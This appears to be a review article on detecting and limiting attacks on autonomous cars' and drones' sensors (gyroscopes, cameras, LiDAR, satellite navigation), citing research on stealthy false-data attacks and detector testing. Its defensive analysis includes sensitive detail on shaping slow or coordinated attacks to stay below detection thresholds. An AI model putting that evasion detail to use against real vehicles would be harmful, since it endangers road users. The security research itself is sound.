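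The best protection is probably to base the car's response on what it can still measure. Suppose the camera's gyroscope is clearly under attack, but LiDAR, radar and a second camera give consistent readings of the road ahead. The car can log the attack, stop using the gyroscope and drive on, perhaps a little more slowly. It should stop only if it no longer has enough trustworthy data to drive, and then preferably at the side of the road. An attacker would have to disturb several sensors at once to force a stop.

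### Which sensor is wrong?

To drive on safely when two sensors disagree, the car needs a third source of data to identify which one to ignore. If the gyroscope reports a turn and the camera shows none, the gyroscope could be under attack, or the car could be turning while someone interferes with the camera. The difference between the left and right wheel speeds, for example, can show whether the car is turning, if the attack hasn't affected those readings too.

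*Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* works out how to do this for LiDAR and cameras. The method compares distances. Two cameras side by side see the same object at slightly different places in their pictures, and the difference, called disparity, is larger for closer objects:

disparity = focal length × distance between the cameras ÷ distance to the object

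Suppose two cameras sit half a metre apart and each has a focal length of 700 pixels. A car 10 metres away then has a disparity of 35 pixels, meaning its position differs by 35 pixels between the two images. LiDAR measures the distance directly, and the software converts it into a disparity for comparison. If someone adds false LiDAR points 7 metres away, they convert to 50 pixels, which doesn't match the cameras' 35. The software counts a pixel as inconsistent if the two values differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the smaller one. It raises an alarm when the share of inconsistent pixels passes a threshold.

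The check needs at least three sensors, either a LiDAR and two cameras or three cameras. Three can detect an attack but can't identify which sensor was attacked, because interference with any of them makes the disparities disagree. To identify the target, the researchers used four sensors, one LiDAR and three cameras. They chose one camera as a reference and ran the check on every group of three that included it, so an attack on each sensor produces a different pattern of alarms.

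| Sensor under attack | LiDAR, camera 1, reference | LiDAR, camera 2, reference | Camera 1, camera 2, reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Alarm | Alarm | None |
| Camera 1 | Alarm | None | Alarm |
| Camera 2 | None | Alarm | Alarm |
| Reference camera | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The patterns are reliable only if the attack affects at most one of the four sensors. Each extra camera raises that limit by one.

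The researchers added false points to the LiDAR data, or a bright spot to a picture, in real driving recordings. With thresholds that 1% of clean samples exceeded, the method identified the attacked sensor 98.15% of the time on average. With thresholds that 5% exceeded, this fell to 95.75%, because false alarms change the pattern of alarms used to identify the sensor. For example, if an attack on the LiDAR sets off the first two checks and the third raises a false alarm, the pattern is the same as for an attack on the reference camera. The car would then discard a healthy camera and keep using the false LiDAR data.

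False alarms also cause problems when there is no attack. If only one of the three alarms goes off, the result matches none of the patterns, so software could safely treat it as an error. The published procedure doesn't check for this, so it would identify a healthy sensor as the source of the problem. A carmaker could easily add the check, and could also wait for the same pattern to appear several times before switching anything off.

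### Repairing the reading

A car might also be able to recover the true reading from the false one. Jeong, Kim and colleagues tried this on drones' gyroscopes and accelerometers in *Un-Rocking Drones* (2023). They wanted a drone to finish its mission during a long attack, whereas earlier recovery methods worked for only a few seconds. They also assumed the attacker could disturb all of these sensors at once, so the drone couldn't switch to an unaffected one.

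Their method relies on sampling jitter, the slight variation in the intervals at which a drone's software reads its sensors. Jitter turns the smooth false wave that resonance would otherwise produce into something more like random noise.

A steady wave keeps to one frequency, so a simple filter can often remove it. Jitter spreads the wave over many frequencies, including those the drone needs for steering, and in the team's experiments even a little resonance could then cause a crash. One proposed defence deliberately varies the sampling times so that an attacker can't control the false reading, but Jeong and colleagues argue that this makes the drone easier to crash.

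But engineers have good tools for removing noise, and the team used one called a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to turn a noisy signal back into a clean one. It needs no data from other sensors. The team tested it on physical sensors and in drone simulators, including one that ran the software on a real flight-control board.

A car that ran such a network all the time wouldn't have to wait for an alarm or decide whether to believe one. But the network might mistake a real jolt or the start of a real skid for noise and smooth it away. It would also have less evidence of tampering if the attacker produced a slow, smooth false turn. To prevent blur, the network would have to repair the reading before it reached the image stabiliser, probably inside the camera, where there is little computing power to spare.

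## Can an attack pass for ordinary motion?

An attack can pass for ordinary motion, at least in simulations. A stealthy attack changes the monitored data in ways that are hard to tell from normal variation. The change may be too small to cross the detector's threshold, or it may grow so slowly that it resembles the drift of a warming sensor. The attacker may also falsify several readings at once so that they still agree. Most of the evidence concerns attackers who can rewrite the data directly, and it is much less clear that anyone could do the same with sound aimed at a moving car.

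### How far a small error can move a car

Suppose a car is travelling along a straight road at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its gyroscope reports a turn of 0.5 degrees per second that isn't happening. If the steering cancels this false turn, the car really turns at 0.5 degrees per second the other way. After four seconds it points 2 degrees away from the direction of the road, and it has moved sideways by about:

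½ × speed × rotation rate × time² = ½ × 20 × 0.0087 × 4² ≈ 1.4 metres

with the rotation rate in radians per second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it would reach the line after about 3.1 seconds.

This is a worst case. It assumes that the speed and the false reading stay constant, the steering follows the gyroscope completely, and nothing else corrects the car's course.

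Such an error would barely affect the visual-inertial comparison. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and 30 frames per second, the false turn shifts the residual by 0.29 pixels per frame, or about 0.15 standard deviations if the normal noise is 2 pixels. The CUSUM test described earlier subtracts an allowance of 0.25 standard deviations per frame, so its total still tends to fall during the attack. With a threshold of 20, the earlier formula gives an average wait of about two minutes before an alarm.

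Lowering the detection threshold would limit what an undetected attack can do, but it could cause more false alarms. According to *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026), the worst error such an attack can cause shrinks in proportion to the threshold. In simulations of 1,000 randomly generated systems, the threshold could often be set 25% below the level that rules out false alarms without causing many of them. That cut would still leave the worst error at three quarters of its original size.

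Measuring the car's position in its lane works much better, because the position error keeps growing even when the rotation error is constant. If the car raises an alarm once it is 0.3 metres from where it should be, the false turn in this example triggers the alarm after 1.9 seconds. If the car takes another half-second to respond, it will have drifted about 0.5 metres, which is still inside the lines. Matching LiDAR scans to a stored map can also reveal an error of this size, though bad weather or an outdated map makes the match less reliable.

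Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built a lane check of this kind. It compares the car's position in the lane, measured by camera, with the position the car's software calculates from satellite navigation, LiDAR and an IMU. On sensor recordings from real drives, it caught every satellite-spoofing attack before the car would have touched a lane line, and raised no false alarms. A detector adapted from drone research, which predicts the vehicle's motion from its controls, did little better than guessing. The team explains that cars are harder to model at speed and on bends, and that an error of less than half a metre can take a car out of its lane.

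The lane check needs painted lines, but only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on a stretch of road without them. That figure depends on the kind of attack. This one could not control when a large error would appear, but an attacker who could might wait for an unmarked junction. Shen and colleagues also left out attackers who interfere with the lane camera and the positioning system at the same time. That gap matters for acoustic attacks, because the journal version of the Poltergeist attack also targets lane detectors.

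### Slow changes that look like drift

Every gyroscope drifts a little, as the one in Cuttini and colleagues' untouched camera did, so a detector has to accept changes of that size and speed. If an attack produces the same change, no threshold can distinguish it from drift using a single reading.

The history of the readings may still distinguish an attack from natural drift, because drift usually continues a long-running trend, while an attack starts at a particular moment. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) uses this difference to protect drones' satellite navigation. Its software fits a trend to the drift during a period known to be free of attack, extends the trend forwards, and looks for the moment when the measurements depart from it. This needs about ten seconds of clean data; with less, the drift and the attack look alike, and the estimate gets worse. A car attacked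 as it was switched on would therefore have no reliable trend for comparison.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, monitor slow change in another way. Their software uses a simple motion model to predict a drone's next position, speed and orientation, then measures how far the prediction was from the drone's reported state. It averages these differences over a sliding window, so a brief gust has little effect but a persistent error raises the average. The threshold comes from normal flights:

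threshold = normal average + 2.5 × standard deviation

In normal simulated flight, the average was 0.016 and the standard deviation 0.006, which puts the threshold at 0.031. When the researchers added a slowly growing error to the IMU readings, the alarm came on average 6.8 seconds before the drone became visibly unstable. Its median position error at that point was still below 0.12 metres. With irregular delays in the control software, the alarm came 5.1 seconds before visible instability.

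There were no false alarms in 20 normal runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14% of flights. The lead time is also uncertain. The paper's introduction describes an alarm after about 12 seconds and a conventional detector reacting only after about 40, a much longer lead than 6.8 seconds. The two comparisons may not measure the same thing, and the paper doesn't reconcile them.

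Ganiuly and colleagues tested only a drone in a simulator, and their attacker did not try to stay below 0.031. A car can leave its lane while driving smoothly, so a detector for cars should be judged by how long before lane departure its alarm sounds, rather than by whether it sounds before visible instability.

### False readings that agree with each other

A detector that compares two sensors measures only the difference between them. If a gyroscope and a camera both indicate a false turn of 0.5 radians per second, the difference is zero and the detector misses the attack. If the detector also compares the gyroscope with the wheel speeds, the false turn shows up as a difference between those two.

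Drone swarms have the same weakness. Drones can check their satellite positions by measuring how far apart they are, but if an attack moves every reported position 50 metres east, the positions still match those distances. The swarm needs some measurements relative to the ground to notice the shift.

Such blind spots can exist in a detector that does well in ordinary tests. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026), Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues studied a detector that monitored 17 sensor channels on a hydraulic test rig. It flagged 82.8% of random disturbances to a single channel, with a false-positive rate of 3.18%. The team then considered an attacker who controlled one to four channels and wanted to change a particular conclusion, such as whether a valve was healthy. In 64.7% of the audited cases, some small,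 coordinated change would affect the conclusion while leaving the detector's output the same, to a first approximation.

This detector's blind spots came mostly from reducing its data to eight numbers. An attacker who could scale or shift each of four channels also had eight quantities to adjust, which was often enough to keep those numbers unchanged. A version that kept all 85 numbers had no exact blind spots. An approximate blind spot doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because larger changes can still trigger the alarm.

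An independent measurement can prevent an attack from passing for ordinary motion. In data on crop yields, the same team found six combinations of sources that could mislead a simple detector. A direct check on fertiliser use reduced these to two, and a further check on the area planted eliminated both. The same geometry applies to vehicles, which suggests that a carmaker should consider what an extra sensor measures before how accurate it is.

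*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates an attack that falsifies a car's measured position in its lane. The car moved up to 1.25 metres from its intended path and stayed beyond the 0.9-metre limit for 9.21 seconds. All seven monitors were set to raise alarms 1% of the time in normal driving. During the attack, none raised alarms more than 2.4% of the time, compared with 66% to 100% for cruder attacks.

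This attacker had access to the vehicle's internal network and could read and replace its messages, which an attacker cannot do with sound. The simulated vehicle was also small and traveled at only 20 km/h. Still, the result shows that a lane check can be no more reliable than the lane measurement it uses, and a car that gets this measurement from a single source has no independent way to check it.

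### What does "stealthy against any detector" mean?

An attack may evade a detector only because the detector is poor. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) asked when an attack could evade every possible detector. They studied vehicles and machines that steer themselves using both images and other sensor readings.

They call an attack *strictly stealthy* if no detector can have a true-positive rate above its false-positive rate. The best a defender can then do is guess. They also allow a small advantage, written ε (epsilon). An attack is ε-stealthy if, for every detector:

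true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ ε

Suppose a residual can only be small, medium or large. In normal driving these values occur 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and during an attack 75%, 18% and 7%. The best detector raises an alarm on medium and large values, because the attack makes both more common. Its true-positive rate is 25% and its false-positive rate is 20%, a difference of 5 percentage points. No detector can get a larger difference from this residual, so ε is 0.05.

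The definition applies to the whole record of measurements, not just the latest one, so it also covers CUSUM and other tests that add up evidence over time. But "any detector" means any detector that uses only the data the attacker has falsified, so the claim doesn't cover one with an extra, uncompromised sensor.

The proof works by splitting the vehicle's true position into two parts:

true position = position the sensors report + hidden error

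The attack is both harmful and stealthy if the hidden error grows large while the reported position keeps behaving like that of a normal vehicle. The vehicle's own controller helps hide the attack because it keeps steering the reported position back to the middle of the lane, so the detector receives data that look like good driving.

An attack that passes for ordinary motion can work only if small errors grow when nothing corrects them. This happens with an upright pendulum, which falls after a slight lean, and with a car's position in its lane. At 25 metres per second, an uncorrected heading error of 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) moves a car sideways by 2.5 centimetres every second, or 75 centimetres in half a minute.

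For an attack to stay hidden, the controller also has to settle quickly. The start of an attack leaves a small disturbance in the reported position, which is the detector's best chance to catch it. A controller that removes disturbances faster leaves less to detect, so better control can make a stealthy attack easier. Making the car drive less precisely would weaken the attacker's guarantees, but passengers wouldn't accept a car that drove that way.

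The proof assumes an attacker who knows exactly how the vehicle responds to its controls and can replace both the images and the other sensor readings. If that response is linear, so that doubling an input doubles the effect, the attacker doesn't need to estimate the vehicle's true state. If it is nonlinear, a good running estimate helps. ε can come arbitrarily close to zero if the estimate is perfect, but otherwise the attacker has to trade harm against stealth. Attackers may need less knowledge in practice than the proof assumes, because the attacker that ud din and Ahmed simulated had no model of the vehicle and learned what it needed from recordings of normal driving.

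Khazraei and colleagues simulated two cases. In one, a camera filmed a pendulum that a motor kept upright. The attack brought the pendulum down, and the residual stayed at its normal level when the attacker's estimate was accurate but rose as the estimate got worse. In the other, a car drove at 25 metres per second and steered using camera images and a heading sensor. The attack moved it away from the centre of the road to either side. Two detectors, one of them a CUSUM test, had thresholds that gave a 5% false-positive rate. Over 1,000 runs, they raised alarms about as often during the attack as before it.

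The simulations support the general idea of a stealthy attack better than they support the exact theorem. One condition requires a measure of how nonlinear the system is to be smaller than a measure of how fast it settles. For the pendulum, the published values make the first at least 0.066 and the second 0.057, so the condition fails. For the car, both come to about 0.032, although the paper prints 0.0106 for the first. The attacks still worked, because the theorem's conditions guarantee that a stealthy attack exists but one can also exist without them. A vehicle that fails the conditions is therefore not necessarily safe.

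The theorem doesn't show that a physical attack can meet the conditions. Khazraei and colleagues write that physical spoofing may not be able to falsify images in the required way, and they expect the attacker to tamper with the camera's software or its connection instead. The false images have to show the road as it would look from a different place in every frame. When a car moves sideways, nearby lane markings shift a long way in the picture and distant ones hardly move. A disturbed stabiliser instead shifts or blurs the whole picture, which a detector could look for.

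### Banshee's camera movements

The drone study *Banshee* shows how one monitor can miss a real acoustic attack that another easily detects. Li and colleagues disturbed the gimbal that steadies a drone's camera while the drone was following a person or a vehicle. They wanted the tracking software to switch to another target nearby.

The attack disrupted tracking in 93.6% of simulated trials. The tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0% and lost its target in 18.6%. In physical trials, the attack disrupted tracking in 95.5% and caused a switch in 79.1%. The physical results come mostly from a drone sitting on a platform, which was used in 100 of the 110 trials. The drone hovered in the air in the other ten, and tracking failed in eight of them. The conference reviewers noted that the flights involved few targets, controlled scenes and a sound source close to the drone.

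A confidence monitor would have missed the switch, because the tracker had found a perfectly good target, just not the right one.

A lost target may also look like the effect of wind. In simulated gusts with no attack, one of the five trackers lost its target in 75% of trials. An operator who saw a tracker lose its target on a windy day would have no particular reason to suspect an acoustic attack.

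The camera's movement is harder to disguise. In successful simulated trials, the gimbal swung by up to about 30 degrees on average. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a swing of that size moves the centre of the scene by nearly 580 pixels. Faster swings made the attack more successful but also more noticeable, and long attacks were more noticeable too. Doubling the camera's frame rate to 60 frames per second made the attack less effective because the scene moved less between frames. Li and colleagues also found that limiting how fast the gimbal could turn reduced the attack's success, so a drone could apply such a limit after an alarm.

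They propose visual odometry as a check but do not report testing it. It should also reveal the swing, unless the attacker deceives the visual measurement too.

### Could an attacker fool the camera too?

A moving picture alone can mislead visual odometry. Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks*, projected a drifting pattern onto a screen in front of a real, stationary camera. Within 30 seconds, the tracking program ORB-SLAM3, using only that camera, estimated that it had travelled up to 252 metres. In a simulated warehouse, the same attack made a drone's estimated altitude rise, so the drone flew downwards. The simulator allowed it to pass through the floor, and its path ended about 70 metres below.

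The pattern had to fill much of the view. In simulation, the effect weakened once the screen covered less than about half of the picture, and in the physical test the camera was only 0.8 to 1.3 metres from the screen. The researchers consider the attack unlikely to work outdoors. They suggest adding an IMU or LiDAR. Either should help. A stationary IMU, for example, wouldn't register the start of the apparent 252-metre journey.

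To defeat a visual-inertial detector, an attacker would have to inject false signals into both the camera and the gyroscope and make the two false motions match. In the running example, a false turn of 0.5 radians per second should move the picture by 17 pixels per frame. If the picture moved by 16 or 18, the difference would be half the normal noise, too small to notice in one frame. CUSUM would still catch it after a few seconds, because it adds up any lasting difference of more than half a pixel. The two false motions would therefore have to agree to within about 3% for as long as the attack lasted.

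Sound is poorly suited to imitating ordinary motion. In earlier attacks, the attacker often controlled a sensor for only a second or two before the signal fell out of sync. The attack in *Banshee* had to track the camera's direction and correct itself continuously, and Li and colleagues attribute most of the failed switches to noise in the acoustic control. These difficulties support the AD2 developers' argument that real interference is too imprecise for an adaptive attack to evade a detector.

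The precision an attacker needs depends on how much error the detector tolerates. A false turn of 0.5 degrees per second needs no matching video, because it is smaller than the error the detector allows. The imprecision of physical attacks is good protection against large, coordinated deceptions, but another method, such as the lane check, has to catch small ones.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

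An adaptive attacker knows the detector and shapes the attack to avoid it. Few detectors in this field have faced one, and a high true-positive rate against fixed attacks is little evidence of how they would do. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) noted that "it is very easy to create attacks that can be detected". They launched several random attacks on a water-treatment plant built for research and found that their detector would have scored 100%.

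One proposal for comparing detectors is to assume that the attacker will always avoid the alarm, and to measure how much damage is still possible. Plotting the worst undetected damage against the average time between false alarms gives a curve for each detector. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

For a car, the damage could be measured as the distance it moves sideways before the alarm. The table gives this distance for the CUSUM test with a threshold of 20 and a car travelling at 20 metres per second, assuming the steering follows the gyroscope and nothing else corrects it.

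| False turn | Average delay before the alarm | Sideways movement by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees per second | 0.3 seconds | 0.1 metres |
| 5 degrees per second | 0.6 seconds | 0.3 metres |
| 2 degrees per second | 2.0 seconds | 1.4 metres |
| 1 degree per second | 9 seconds | 14 metres |
| 0.5 degrees per second | About 2 minutes | Far off the road |

The gentlest attack does the most harm because the detector takes longest to catch it, so a tester who tried only the strongest attacks would conclude that the detector works very well. A lane check that reacts at 0.3 metres would limit the drift in each of the last three rows to roughly 0.3 metres plus the distance the car drifts while responding. Seeing this effect would require a test of the whole car rather than the gyroscope detector alone.

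In the same calculation, lowering the CUSUM threshold from 20 to 10 reduces the movement in the third row from 1.4 metres to 0.3 metres. But it also reduces the average time between false alarms, under ideal noise, from 2.9 hours to 69 seconds.

Urbina and colleagues found that tests that add up residuals over time limit the damage from stealthy attacks better than tests that evaluate each reading separately, which most earlier research had used. In the example, too, the CUSUM test catches the turn of 2 degrees per second in two seconds, while a single-frame test with the same false-alarm rate would take about 13 minutes.

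Anyone testing a car's detector in this way should first write down which sensors the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows. They should then set the threshold using attack-free driving and keep it fixed. A separate team that knows the detector and its threshold fully should look for the most harmful error that raises no alarm. Shen and colleagues did something close to this for their lane check. They gave an idealised attacker full knowledge of the defence and found that the attacker could not make the car deviate as far as intended without raising the alarm.

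The separate team can't try every combination of sensors, so Chebolu and colleagues calculate which combinations a detector monitors most weakly and check those first. Ten checks in this order found a median of four real failures, compared with none in random order. A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly each combination affects the outcome, did about as well.

Testing of this sort helps show how often detectors miss attacks. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that a designer can estimate the false-alarm rate from attack-free data, but that the rate of missed attacks is harder to estimate without representative examples of attacks. Carmakers' risk assessments may not show which attacks would be missed either. When ud din and Ahmed applied the scoring method of ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity,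 their stealthy attack received the same maximum risk value as four attacks that the monitors caught easily. The score combines how harmful an attack is with how feasible it is, and leaves out whether the car's monitors would detect it.

Software is the sensible place to start, because a program can add thousands of small errors to recorded drives and find the ones the detector misses. Sound may be unable to produce those errors, so the final stage has to use a real signal and a real sensor, in a shielded laboratory or on a closed track. The difference between the two stages' results would show how much the imprecision of a physical attack protects a car. Nobody appears to have published that figure.
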